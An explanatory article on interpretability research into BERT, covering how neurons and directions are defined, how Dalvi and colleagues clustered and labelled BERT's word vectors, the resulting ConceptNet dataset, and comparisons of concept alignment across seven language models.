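# What neurons and directions in BERT-style language models represent, and how researchers classify it

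## Neurons, directions and concepts in BERT

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. For every word or piece of a word in a text, each layer of the model produces a list of 768 numbers. Search and document-classification systems work with these lists instead of the text. The numbers result from training, and nobody assigned them a meaning, so one branch of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) tries to work out what they respond to. Researchers look for the words or sentences that make a number large and sort what they find into categories such as spellings, word classes, grammatical roles, named groups of people and facts. Much of the literature is about whether any of the numbers stands for one simple thing, which would make the sorting easier.

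### From a sentence to vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers, 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and vectors (lists of numbers) of length 768. BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of length 1,024.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually a single piece, while "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The tokenizer also adds a classification token (CLS), which corresponds to no word, to the start of every input. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two passages. The starting vector's 768 numbers therefore encode both the token's identity and its position.

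A word can be split into several pieces, each with its own vector, so researchers have to decide how to get one vector for the whole word. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses the vector of the last piece, while *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) averages the vectors of all the pieces. This small difference in method gives a word like "flightless" a different vector in each paper.

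The starting vectors pass through 12 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the input, to the left and to the right, and forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel. Each outputs 64 numbers per token, and a matrix mixes the resulting 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses them back to 768. Each block adds its output to the vector that came in and rescales the sum. At the end, every token has 13 vectors, the starting vector from the embedding layer and one from each of the 12 layers.

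Devlin and colleagues trained BERT as a masked language model, meaning that it learned to fill in hidden words. They chose 15% of the tokens at random as prediction targets. If "hairy" is the target in "my dog is hairy", the model receives a blank in its place 80% of the time, a random word ("my dog is apple") 10% of the time, and the original word the remaining 10%. Because the input doesn't show whether an ordinary-looking word is a target, training pushes every token's vector, not only those at the blanks, to carry information about its context. At the same time, they trained the model to tell from the CLS vector whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. The training text came from a corpus of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

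Many classifiers built on BERT use the CLS vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, because it was trained on next-sentence prediction.

Researchers still often study BERT because people still use it. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, report that retrieval and classification pipelines quite often run on the original BERT, and *moBERTo* (2026) describes BERT and its successors as the backbone of numerous language-processing pipelines. New interpretability work also studies it, including *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026). Current masked models still learn by predicting hidden tokens, but their design has changed. In its base size, Warner and colleagues' ModernBERT has 22 layers and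 1,152 gated inner units per feed-forward block. It accepts 8,192 tokens where BERT accepts 512, and it handles position inside attention instead of adding a position vector at the start. Its training hides 30% of the tokens and drops the next-sentence task. A result about a particular BERT neuron therefore does not carry over directly to such a model, and *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) remarks that work on what each layer encodes has rarely gone beyond BERT.

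### Two things that go by the name of neuron

Papers on BERT use "neuron" for two different quantities, and their counts make no sense until the two are apart.

A hidden dimension is one of the 768 numbers in the vector that a layer outputs for a token. Durrani and colleagues call each of these dimensions a neuron, however complicated the operation that produced it. They count the embedding layer as well as the 12 transformer layers, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

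A feed-forward neuron is one of the 3,072 inner units between the expansion and the compression in a feed-forward block. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them. Each has 768 input weights *w*, a constant *b* and 768 output weights *v*. For a token whose vector is *x* when it enters the block, the neuron's activation is

*a* = GELU(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* · *x* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and GELU is a smooth function that maps strongly negative inputs to almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron then contributes *a* times *v* to the block's output. The weights on the two sides of these units come to 2 × 768 × 3,072, about 4.7 million per layer, or roughly two thirds of the layer's parameters. Vijayakumar (2022), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, a survey of research on these units,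 describes a reading of them as a memory: the input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and the output weights are a value that pushes the prediction towards certain words.

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any network component, including attention heads, so it allows both senses of the word. This ambiguity causes confusion. Vijayakumar's survey classifies the experiments by Durrani and colleagues as studies of feed-forward activations, but their total of 9,984 neurons fits the layer outputs and cannot be a count of inner feed-forward units.

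A feed-forward neuron has something like an off state, because GELU maps most negative inputs to nearly zero, so it makes sense to ask which texts activate it. A hidden dimension takes both positive and negative values, and a strongly negative value may be as informative as a strongly positive one. There is also less reason to expect a hidden dimension to mean anything by itself. The matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks mix all 768 numbers, so one could rotate the hidden vectors and adjust the matrices to match without changing what those blocks compute. The rotation would, however, affect the rescaling after each block, which treats each dimension separately. Feed-forward neurons can't be rotated in this way, because GELU acts on each of them separately. This argument only concerns what to expect, and a single hidden dimension may still track something.

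### Directions

A direction is a weighted combination of hidden dimensions. A token's activation along a direction is the dot product of the token's vector and the direction's weights, the same operation as *w* · *x* above.

Suppose that vectors had three numbers instead of 768. Let the direction be (0.6, 0, 0.8), and take two tokens with the vectors (2, −1, 0.5) and (2, 3, −1.5). The first token's activation is

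0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6

and the second's is

0.6 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = 0.

The two tokens differ clearly along the direction, but a researcher who looked only at the first hidden dimension would see no difference, because its value is 2 for both. A single hidden dimension is itself a direction, with one weight of 1 and the others 0. In this example, the first dimension is the direction (1, 0, 0). The input weights of a feed-forward neuron also form a direction, so both kinds of neuron are directions that the architecture singles out. A layer has only 768 hidden dimensions but infinitely many possible directions.

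The dot product depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. Doubling the first token's vector to (4, −2, 1) doubles its activation to 3.2. Studies that compare only angles discard length, and *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* criticises geometric work for seldom taking it into account. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026), by contrast, uses the length of BERT's vectors at layer 8 as a signal of which tokens contribute most to the representation.

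Much of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model stores features as directions in its activation space. If the hypothesis is true, a neuron may look meaningless only because it doesn't line up with the directions that represent features.

### Concepts and the labels linguists already had

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept, loosely by their own account, as a meaningful group of words, meaning one whose words share some linguistic relation. Words that begin with "anti" form a lexical concept (based on spelling), first-person singular verbs a morphological one (based on word form), words that occur at a certain position in a sentence a syntactic one, and names of ice-hockey teams a semantic one. If a human annotator can find no relation in a group, Dalvi and colleagues call it uninterpretable, though they grant that BERT may pick up relations that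 people cannot recognise. Whether a group counts as a concept therefore depends on human recognition as much as on the model.

The levels overlap in some cases. For example, Dalvi and colleagues classify capitalisation as a lexical property but note that it also has a morphological role in English, where it marks names. Similarly, a suffix such as "ful" is a string of letters that also turns a noun into an adjective, while a string such as "ome" has no such function.

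To avoid inventing categories from scratch, researchers borrow labels that linguists and psychologists had already defined. Sajjad and colleagues show how several of these apply to one sentence, "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". Six schemes recur:

- Part-of-speech tags give the word class; "receives" is a third-person singular verb in the present tense.
- Semantic tags give the kind of meaning, so that "Obama" is a person and "USA" a geopolitical entity.
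- Chunks divide a sentence into short phrases; "the" opens a noun phrase and "capital" continues it.
- CCG supertags (from combinatory categorial grammar) record what a word must combine with; "receives" needs an object, a prepositional phrase and a subject to make a sentence.
- WordNet is a lexical database that groups words by meaning, with headings such as food and plants.
- LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a set of word lists for psychological categories such as emotion, space and work.

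The annotation schemes differ greatly in how many labels they have. Dalvi and colleagues use versions with 22 chunk tags, 44 part-of-speech tags, 73 semantic tags and 1,272 CCG supertags. A finding that BERT matches one scheme better than another may partly reflect these sizes, because a group of words is more likely to share a label when there are 44 to choose from than when there are 1,272.

WordNet and LIWC are lexicons, so a researcher looks up each word's label without considering the sentence around it. The other four schemes need a tagger that takes the sentence into account, and Dalvi and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier to do this. This is somewhat circular, because a model related to the one under study supplies the labels used to interpret it. People annotated the tagger's training data, which limits the problem, but the tagger's errors may still match BERT's own groupings.

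Sajjad and colleagues distinguish methods that start with a concept and search for its neurons from methods that start with a neuron and search for its concept. A researcher who starts with a concept can find only what the tag set contains. Dalvi and colleagues object that this narrows the view of the model and lets human bias into the choice of categories. A researcher who starts with a neuron reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. This takes judgement, and it is easy to get wrong when the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

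### Four principles of sorting

Once researchers have some idea of what a unit (a neuron, a direction or a group of vectors) responds to, they classify the finding in one of four ways.

| Sorting principle | What decides the category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic level | The kind of property that the words share | Words that begin with "anti" belong to the lexical level |
| Context needed | How much surrounding text one needs to recognise the pattern | "9.6" is a percentage or a sum of money depending on the words next to it |
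| Geometry in activation space | Whether the concept sits on one dimension, along a direction or in a cluster of nearby vectors | A concept that shows up only when one combines the values of many dimensions |
| Effect on the model's output | What happens to a prediction when a researcher alters the unit | A neuron that a researcher sets to zero to test whether BERT still fills in a country's capital |

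A concept's class under one principle does not determine its class under the others. City names are a semantic concept by linguistic level, but the context needed to identify them varies, since "Washington" may be a city or a person and "Copenhagen" is rarely ambiguous. Neither fact determines whether city names occupy one hidden dimension or fifty. Sajjad and colleagues call a neuron that encodes a single concept alone a focused neuron, and neurons that do so only in combination group neurons. Methods that examine neurons one by one, as most corpus searches do, will miss the groups.

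The amount of context a concept spans also limits which vectors a study can use. For a word-level concept, the obvious choice is the word's own vector. For a pattern that spans a phrase or a sentence, researchers have to combine the activations of several words. Some use the CLS vector instead, which is easier to justify after the model has been fine-tuned on a task that uses it.

Classifying neurons by their effect on the output differs somewhat from the first three principles, which can rely entirely on correlations between the words in a text and the neurons' activation values. Sajjad and colleagues point out that correlational methods do not in themselves show whether a neuron matters to the model's performance. A pattern can be present in the vectors without the later layers using it. To test whether the model uses a neuron, researchers remove it or fix its value and observe the prediction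 (ablation), or they calculate how much each neuron contributed to a given answer (attribution). Both tests can identify a neuron as important for one prediction without showing which concept it encodes, so researchers who want to know both must also examine the texts that activate it.

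## The labels people gave to clusters of BERT's word vectors

Researchers can find concepts in BERT without fixing the categories in advance by grouping its word vectors and then asking people to name the groups. Dalvi and colleagues did this with the last layer of BERT-base-cased, the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. Each group, or cluster, is a set of tokens whose vectors lie close together in the 768-dimensional space. A cluster is neither a neuron nor a direction, and whether a token belongs to it may depend on all 768 dimensions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a 2025 survey, refers to Dalvi and colleagues' definition of a concept.

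### From news text to 1,000 clusters

The text came from a collection of 2018 news articles with 359 million tokens. Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences at random, about 5 million tokens, and cut these down to about 210,000 tokens. They dropped words that occurred only once and closed-class words, the small, fixed set of grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "she". They also write that they dropped tokens with a frequency above 10. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same group, instead describes a cap of 10 occurrences per word. The cap fits the results better, because one of the labels is for month names, and "January" must occur far more than 10 times in 250,000 news sentences.

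The cuts were necessary because the clustering method compares every vector with every other. For 200,000 vectors that makes about 20 billion pairs, which take up roughly 400 GB of memory.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each token in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Ward's criterion selects the pair whose merger least increases the sum of squared distances between all tokens and the means of their clusters.

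Take four tokens whose vectors have only one number each: 0, 2, 5 and 9. The total starts at 0, because every token is its own mean. Merging 0 and 2 gives a cluster with mean 1 and adds 1² + 1² = 2. Merging 2 and 5 would add 4.5, and merging 5 and 9 would add 8, so 0 and 2 merge. The token at 5 is now 4 away from the mean of the new pair and also 4 away from the token at 9. Ward's criterion doesn't treat these as equal. The cost of a merger is

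increase = *n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *d*²

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two clusters and *d* is the distance between their means. Joining the pair would cost 2/3 × 16 ≈ 10.7, while joining the single token costs 1/2 × 16 = 8. The next merger is therefore 5 with 9, even though 5 is closer to 2 than to 9. At equal distances, large clusters are more expensive to merge than small ones, so the method tends to produce compact groups.

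The algorithm can stop here and return two clusters, {0, 2} and {5, 9}, or continue and merge them into one. The mergers form a tree, in which two clusters that merge directly with each other are siblings.

Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters, averaging about 210 tokens each. They chose this number by trial because two standard procedures for choosing it gave unreliable results. With fewer clusters, many had more than 1,000 tokens, and with more, many had fewer than five different words. Sajjad and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to the number of clusters. Since the vectors depend on context, different occurrences of one word can land in different clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which reuses the procedure, illustrates this with several clusters for the word "trump". Each occurrence goes into exactly one cluster, even if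 it fits two equally well or fits none.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter more than the number of clusters. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared Ward's method with K-means, which assigns each token to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its tokens, and repeats. They ran both on the same 245,000 tokens from the last layer of a BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging, with 600 clusters each. A cluster matched a tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag. K-means matched 60.2% of its clusters and Ward's method 47.8%. On models fine-tuned for semantic tags and CCG supertags, K-means led by 12 and 3 percentage points. Both algorithms used identical vectors in each comparison, but the percentages don't carry over to ordinary BERT because fine-tuning pulls the vectors towards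 the tags.

The choice of clustering algorithm can also change what a cluster seems to be about. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) compares clustering methods on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. For a sentence about economic contraction and rising oil prices, the paper's own method retrieved a cluster about oil prices, GDP and treasury markets. K-means retrieved a broader cluster that mixed oil prices with general stock-market news, and either cluster would pass as a meaningful concept.

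### Naming the clusters

Human annotation is expensive, so Dalvi and colleagues had people label only the last layer, and only 279 of its 1,000 clusters, chosen at random. They report three annotators, but *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022), which describes the annotation platform, mentions six linguists.

The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and could consult the sentences the words came from. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and whether it would form a meaningful group with its sibling cluster, answering each question with yes, no or "can't judge". Whenever they answered yes, they named the group. The list of names started empty and grew from round to round, and a final consolidation step settled disagreements.

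Annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They could also judge a sibling cluster for 187 of them, and 142 of those 187 (75.9%) formed a meaningful larger group with their sibling. For example, a cluster of American rock bands combines with one of British rock bands.

Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

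kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which is substantial by a common convention. Observed agreement on the first question was much higher, at 0.917. But nearly nine in ten clusters were meaningful, so two people answering yes or no at random in those proportions would agree about 78% of the time.

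These kappas probably overstate how reliable the annotation is, because they compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, which the annotators' own answers had shaped, rather than with the other annotators. They also cover only the two yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure how often two people would have chosen the same name for a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues report no control in which annotators judged randomly assembled groups of words. People can often find a theme in a list of words when asked, so it's unclear how much of the 87% comes from this tendency.

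The names seem to depend on who chooses them. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models of programming code and uses the language model GPT-4o to name the clusters. Human evaluators preferred GPT-4o's names to those of human annotators for 83.2% of the semantic labels, but only 38.4% of the syntactic ones.

### What the 174 labels count

Annotators gave the BERT clusters 174 distinct labels: 152 semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. (The appendix gives the total as 183, but the labels it lists add up to 174.) The morphological labels are mostly word classes such as adjective and adverb. The only syntactic label marks words that come first in a sentence.

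These numbers count distinct labels, and one label can apply to many clusters, so they don't show that BERT's last layer is almost entirely about meaning. Dozens of clusters are labeled "proper noun", which counts as a single morphological label, and at least ten clusters share the one syntactic label. There are many semantic labels because people can divide meaning as finely as they like. Of the 152 semantic labels, 29 are for geographical or national origin and 16 are for sport, which probably reflects the news articles as much as BERT. Some labels are hard to tell apart, such as "Germany" and "Germany-related", or "Portugal" and "Portuguese".

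The instructions also favored labels based on meaning. Dalvi and colleagues told the annotators to look for meaning first, then syntax, then anything else, so an annotator who had found a plausible topic had less reason to ask whether the words also shared a grammatical role.

A label may also be narrower or broader than its cluster. The words listed for "activism: demonstration" include "Aggression", "Armored", "Ceasefire" and "Counterfeiting", which suggest conflict and crime more than protest. The animal labels are too broad. Dalvi and colleagues write that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals, but their list has labels only for land and sea animals. The project page, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's *BERT Concept Net*, shows birds as an example of land animals. Three clusters share the land-animal label, so one of them may well be a separate cluster for birds.

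### Clusters with several properties

Many clusters received more than one label, and this makes them multi-faceted concepts. Dalvi and colleagues explain their scheme with a cluster of first names of players in the German football team, all at the start of a sentence. It gets four labels:

- semantic:origin:Germany
- semantic:entertainment:sport:football
- semantic:namedentity:person:firstname
- syntax:position:firstword

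The colons separate levels, from general to specific. Cutting the football label off after "sport" groups the cluster with those for ice hockey, cricket and baseball. Cutting it off after "entertainment" also brings in films and music. The four labels apply together, so a word must have all four properties to match. "Thomas" in the middle of a sentence about the German team lacks only the fourth, and a Brazilian player's first name at the start of a sentence lacks only the first.

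This example is for illustration. No cluster in the published list has exactly these four labels, but some are similar. One consists of names of East Asian people at the start of a sentence, and another of football players' names with no common origin or position. Simpler combinations include superlative adjectives that end in "est" and hyphenated adjectives such as those ending in "-year-old".

The labels on a cluster aren't independent findings, because many of the properties occur together in English. Names have capital letters, so "title case" adds almost nothing to "proper noun". "Germany" adds much more, since most names aren't German. The labels also don't show which of the properties caused the vectors to cluster. To find out whether position in the sentence matters to the footballers' cluster, one would have to move the same names to the middle of comparable sentences and check whether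 their vectors leave the cluster.

Sibling clusters provide some evidence of this kind because they share most properties and differ in one. Dalvi and colleagues found two sibling clusters of decimal numbers. One contains percentages, as in "9.6%" or "2.4 percent", and the other sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros" or "2.4 million dollars". A part-of-speech tagger labels them all as cardinal numbers. The number 9.6 can occur in both clusters, so the split must come from context rather than spelling. Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy in which BERT groups decimals by form and then divides them by meaning.

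The lower level may have a simpler explanation. Percentages come before "%" or "percent", and sums of money come after a currency symbol or before a word ending in "illion". The annotators recorded these neighbours in the labels for the money cluster. A model that encoded only the next or previous token could produce the same two clusters without representing money or proportion in any richer sense. One could test this with sentences where the cue is several words away from the number.

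### How well the clusters match known categories

The annotation covered 279 clusters. To assess all 1,000, Dalvi and colleagues labelled the tokens automatically with the established schemes and counted a cluster as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to it. For the last layer, they found the following:

| Scheme | Aligned clusters out of 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 297 | 30% |
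| Casing | 229 | 23% |
| Semantic tags | 96 | 10% |
| CCG supertags | 87 | 8.7% |
| Chunks | 63 | 6.3% |
| WordNet | 39 | 3.9% |
| First word of the sentence | 35 | 3.5% |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 | 2.0% |
| LIWC | 15 | 1.5% |
| Suffix | 5 | 0.5% |

A cluster of surnames can count in the rows for part of speech, casing and semantic tags at once, so adding up the shares would count some clusters more than once. The figures apply only to the last layer. WordNet and LIWC, for example, match more clusters in the lower layers.

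Dalvi and colleagues then merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse word classes, and the share of aligned clusters rose from 30% to 50%. Merging tags can only raise the number of matches, because a cluster in which 90% of the tokens are past-tense verbs is also one in which at least 90% are verbs. The increase of about 20 percentage points comes from clusters that stay within one broad word class but mix its subclasses, for example singular and plural nouns.

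The criterion concerns only how uniform a cluster is. A cluster of 20 plural nouns is aligned with "plural noun" even if thousands of other plural nouns are scattered elsewhere. Hawasly and colleagues therefore added a measure of coverage, the share of human-defined categories that have at least one matching cluster. In their BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging, this was 60% with both clustering methods. (Sajjad and colleagues print a formula for alignment that divides by the number of words in the human-defined category instead of the cluster. Taken literally, a single cluster would have to contain 90% of all nouns to match "noun", so this is probably a slip.)

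It is also unclear how many matches would occur by chance. With closed-class words removed, most of the remaining tokens are nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, so a cluster is more likely to have a uniform word class. Dalvi and colleagues don't compare their clusters with randomly formed clusters of the same sizes, which would measure this effect.

### The clusters that match nothing

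Dalvi and colleagues sort the unaligned clusters into three kinds, with examples but no counts.

Some clusters combine categories that linguists had already named. One contains only verbs, but in several forms, none of which makes up 90% of the cluster. Another contains singular and plural nouns that WordNet lists under food or plants. As a logical formula, this second cluster would be (singular or plural noun) and (food or plant).

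Other clusters, such as one of compound words, are interpretable but match no category in the standard tag sets. They are "new" only in that sense, since linguists have long studied compounds, and categories such as ice-hockey clubs and months of the year are equally familiar. Dalvi and colleagues make a good case that standard tag sets are too coarse to describe what BERT groups together, but their examples don't establish that BERT has categories people would find unfamiliar.

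The remaining clusters are uninterpretable. If the annotated sample is representative, they make up about 13% of all clusters in the last layer. They would include any categories foreign to people, as well as leftovers that the algorithm had to assign to some cluster, and the annotators could not tell the two apart.

### Why there is only one syntactic label

Syntax may matter more to how the last layer arranges its vectors than the human labels suggest. Annotators gave 152 semantic labels and only one syntactic label, but in the automatic comparison, 87 clusters matched a CCG supertag and 63 matched a chunk tag, both of which are syntactic. Some of these matches may only reflect word class, because nouns, for example, share a few very common supertags. Still, the method itself would probably have missed much of the syntax.

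Dalvi and colleagues removed closed-class words, such as prepositions, articles, pronouns and conjunctions, before clustering. These words express much of English grammar, and without them, clusters such as "prepositions that introduce a place" or "pronouns that serve as subjects" could not form. The clusters also consist of single words, so a relation between two words, such as a verb and its object, can appear only indirectly, if all the objects happen to lie close together. Dalvi and colleagues suggest phrase-level concepts for future work, and Hawasly and colleagues later made a preliminary attempt at clustering phrases.

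The word clouds made the problem worse. People can recognize a group of rivers or diseases from the words alone, but they have to read the sentences to see that the nouns in a seemingly random list all serve as subjects.

Even the one syntactic label, "first word", is ambiguous. BERT-base-cased distinguishes "Attacks" from "attacks", and an ordinary noun usually has a capital letter because it opens a sentence or belongs to a headline. One of the "first word" clusters also has the demonstration label, and the examples given for that label are all capitalised. Capital letters could therefore account for some of what looks like knowledge of sentence position. A lowercased version of BERT would be a better model for testing this knowledge, because it never receives capital letters.

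### Gender roles and demographic groups

One cluster contains "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contains the word "housekeeping" from a headline that mentions no women or housekeepers and praises welfare staff for uncovering an error in disability benefits. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates these jobs with women because of its training data.

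The cluster shows that the vectors for these jobs lie close to those for female relatives, but it is less certain that gender is what the words have in common. They all concern family and household, and an author could equally have labelled the cluster "domestic life". Finding "father", "uncle" and "butler" in the same cluster would rule out gender as the common property, while finding them elsewhere would make the case for a gender association much stronger. The label list has an entry for feminine roles and none for masculine ones, but the annotators looked at fewer than a third of the clusters, so a masculine cluster may exist outside the sample. "Housekeeping" is weak evidence because it resembles "housekeeper" in spelling and meaning, and the algorithm had to assign it to some cluster.

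In the other example, a list of footballers whom a referee had booked, the name "Musa" falls into a cluster of names that Dalvi and colleagues associate with the Arab region. The sentence gives no information about the player's background, so the association must come from the name itself and the training texts that contained it. Many human readers would also guess the player's background from his name. Dalvi and colleagues argue that a downstream system, such as one that decides on loans, should not rely on the background that an applicant's name suggests.

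That harm can occur only if the vectors contain demographic information and the loan system uses it. The clusters are evidence only that the vectors contain it. This is still a concern, because a classifier trained on past discriminatory decisions could use that information. Showing that the loan system does use it would require evidence from its decisions, such as a test that changes only the applicant's name and compares the outcomes.

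Later work relates the clusters more closely to the model's decisions. Alam and colleagues present clusters based on gender or religion as an aid for annotators looking for bias. They also examine models fine-tuned to detect sentiment and hate speech, whose final layers separate negative from positive words. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* clusters the CLS vectors of whole sentences along with the word vectors. A sentence to be classified can then share a cluster with particular words, which gives a starting point for explaining the model's prediction.

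### The BERT ConceptNet dataset

The 279 clusters contain too few tokens for many kinds of study, so Dalvi and colleagues looked for more tokens to add to them. They first tried assigning each new token to the cluster with the nearest mean. This worked poorly, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes.

They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which computes a probability for each cluster from a token's vector. They trained it on 90% of the annotated data, and its precision on the remaining 10% was 75%, so about one assignment in four was wrong. To reduce the errors, they kept an assignment only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.97. They don't report the precision of the assignments that passed this threshold. It is presumably well above 75%, but some of those assignments could still be wrong.

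Dalvi and colleagues ran the classifier on 2 million more news sentences and obtained 997,195 labelled tokens. These tokens make up the BERT ConceptNet dataset. Each token gets all the labels of its cluster. In one sample sentence, "Alam often critiques the government", "Alam" is labelled as a proper noun, person, title case and Muslim name, and the other four words have no labels.

Labels average 5,731 tokens each, but the distribution is very uneven. One cluster of adverbs ending in "ly" has 75,166 tokens, about 7.5% of the dataset, while a cluster of fictional characters has 114 tokens and only five different words. Larger clusters don't always have more variety, as the cluster for dots has 22,547 tokens but only 31 types. QCRI now puts the dataset at 1.7 million labelled tokens in 635,000 sentences, with 219 concepts, and says it is still growing.

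Dalvi and colleagues offer the dataset as a benchmark for interpretability research and used it to compare how many neurons a narrow concept and a broad one require. People named the clusters but didn't check the million tokens one by one. A token is labelled "Muslim name" because its BERT vector resembles those in a cluster that annotators gave that name. The 0.97 threshold also removes borderline tokens, so the concepts look more sharply separated in the dataset than they are in ordinary text. If a researcher finds that a few neurons in BERT predict the label accurately, the result partly reflects how the dataset was built, since BERT's vectors determined which tokens got the label.

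## Which concepts dominate in which layers and models

The 279 named clusters all come from the last layer of one model. Naming clusters by hand in all 13 layers of several models would take an enormous amount of annotation, so researchers use automatic labels to compare layers and models. In 2022, Sajjad and colleagues compared seven models this way using ConceptX, a method that clusters the word vectors of every layer and counts how many clusters match a human-defined concept. (Alam and colleagues' annotation platform is also called ConceptX.)

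### Counting matches in seven models

Two of the seven models are English BERTs, one that distinguishes capital letters (cased) and one that doesn't (uncased). RoBERTa is a BERT trained for longer on more text, and ALBERT is a compact variant whose layers all share one set of parameters. The two multilingual models are mBERT, a BERT trained on about a hundred languages, and XLM-R, the multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa. XLNet, the only one that isn't a masked language model, learns to predict the words of a sentence one after another, in varying orders.

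The text is again news from 2018. Sajjad and colleagues kept words that occurred at least ten times and took up to ten occurrences of each, which gave about 25,000 different words and 250,000 tokens. They grouped each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters with Ward's method. BERT-based taggers, which scored 95% to 97% on their test data, then labeled the words with part-of-speech tags, semantic tags, chunk tags and CCG supertags.

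A cluster matches a category if at least 90% of its words belong to that category. For example, a cluster of 20 verbs might contain 17 past-tense verbs, two past participles and one gerund. The most common tag covers 17/20 = 85% of the words, so the cluster matches no category. If the tagger mistook one participle for a past-tense verb, the share would be 18/20 = 90% and the cluster would match. With taggers that get 3% to 5% of words wrong, such errors must cause some borderline clusters to match and prevent others from matching.

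The formula that Sajjad and colleagues print divides by the number of words in the human-defined category rather than the number in the cluster. Their results can't have come from that formula, because 26% of mBERT's clusters match a part-of-speech tag, yet the average cluster has about 250 tokens, far too few to contain 90% of all nouns or verbs. In an example in their appendix, a cluster that contains only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives, which also implies that they divided by cluster size. Hawasly and colleagues later wrote the formula with cluster size in the denominator.

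The "good" and "great" example also shows why tiny clusters match too easily. The patterns across layers look much the same with 600 clusters as with 1,000, but the percentages probably depend on the number of clusters.

The following figures are averages over all layers. The last two columns use broader categories, for example a single class for all verbs.

| Model | Matches any category | Matches a part-of-speech tag | Matches a broad word class | Matches any category, with broad tags |
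|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 13% | 42% | 61.5% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 16% | 43% | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 18% | 43% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 17% | 42% | 64.0% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 17% | 39% | 55.3% |
| mBERT | 66.0% | 26% | 53% | 77.7% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 24% | 47% | 81.0% |

Including broad word classes raises part-of-speech matches by 22 to 29 percentage points in every model. The 20 verbs above, for instance, now match "verb". The overall match rate rises by only 9 to 14 points, presumably because many of these clusters already matched something else, such as a WordNet heading.

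Sajjad and colleagues also counted how many part-of-speech tags are needed to cover 90% of a cluster. They conclude that combinations of three tags explain a majority of the clusters. This is true of the multilingual models, where three or fewer tags are enough for 60% of the clusters in mBERT and 65% in XLM-R, but not of cased BERT, where they are enough for only 38% (13% need one tag, 11% need two and 14% need three).

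These combinations join tags with "or", whereas the labels on the German footballers' cluster used "and". A label like "past tense or participle or gerund" is loose, and the more tags a label may include, the more clusters will fit it by chance. It can also miss what the words in a cluster have in common. One of the unmatched clusters contains past-tense, present-tense and gerund forms of verbs with similar meanings. The combined tags account for the forms but not the shared meaning, and Sajjad and colleagues concede that such clusters need richer annotation or human judgement. Another cluster mixes names of countries and cities with adjectives for them. The label "place name or adjective" is accurate but omits that the adjectives refer to the places.

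### Which categories account for the matches

The categories overlap, so the shares below do not add up to the overall figures. For example, every suffix match is also a letter-sequence match.

| Category | Share of clusters across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Shared letter sequence | up to 48% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 13% to 26% |
| Suffix | 1% to 25% |
| WordNet | 11% to 21% |
| LIWC | 5% to 16% |
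| Semantic tags | 7% to 16% |
| CCG supertags | up to 14% |
| Casing | 7% to 11% |
| Chunks | up to 7% |
| First word, last word, prefix | under 1% each |

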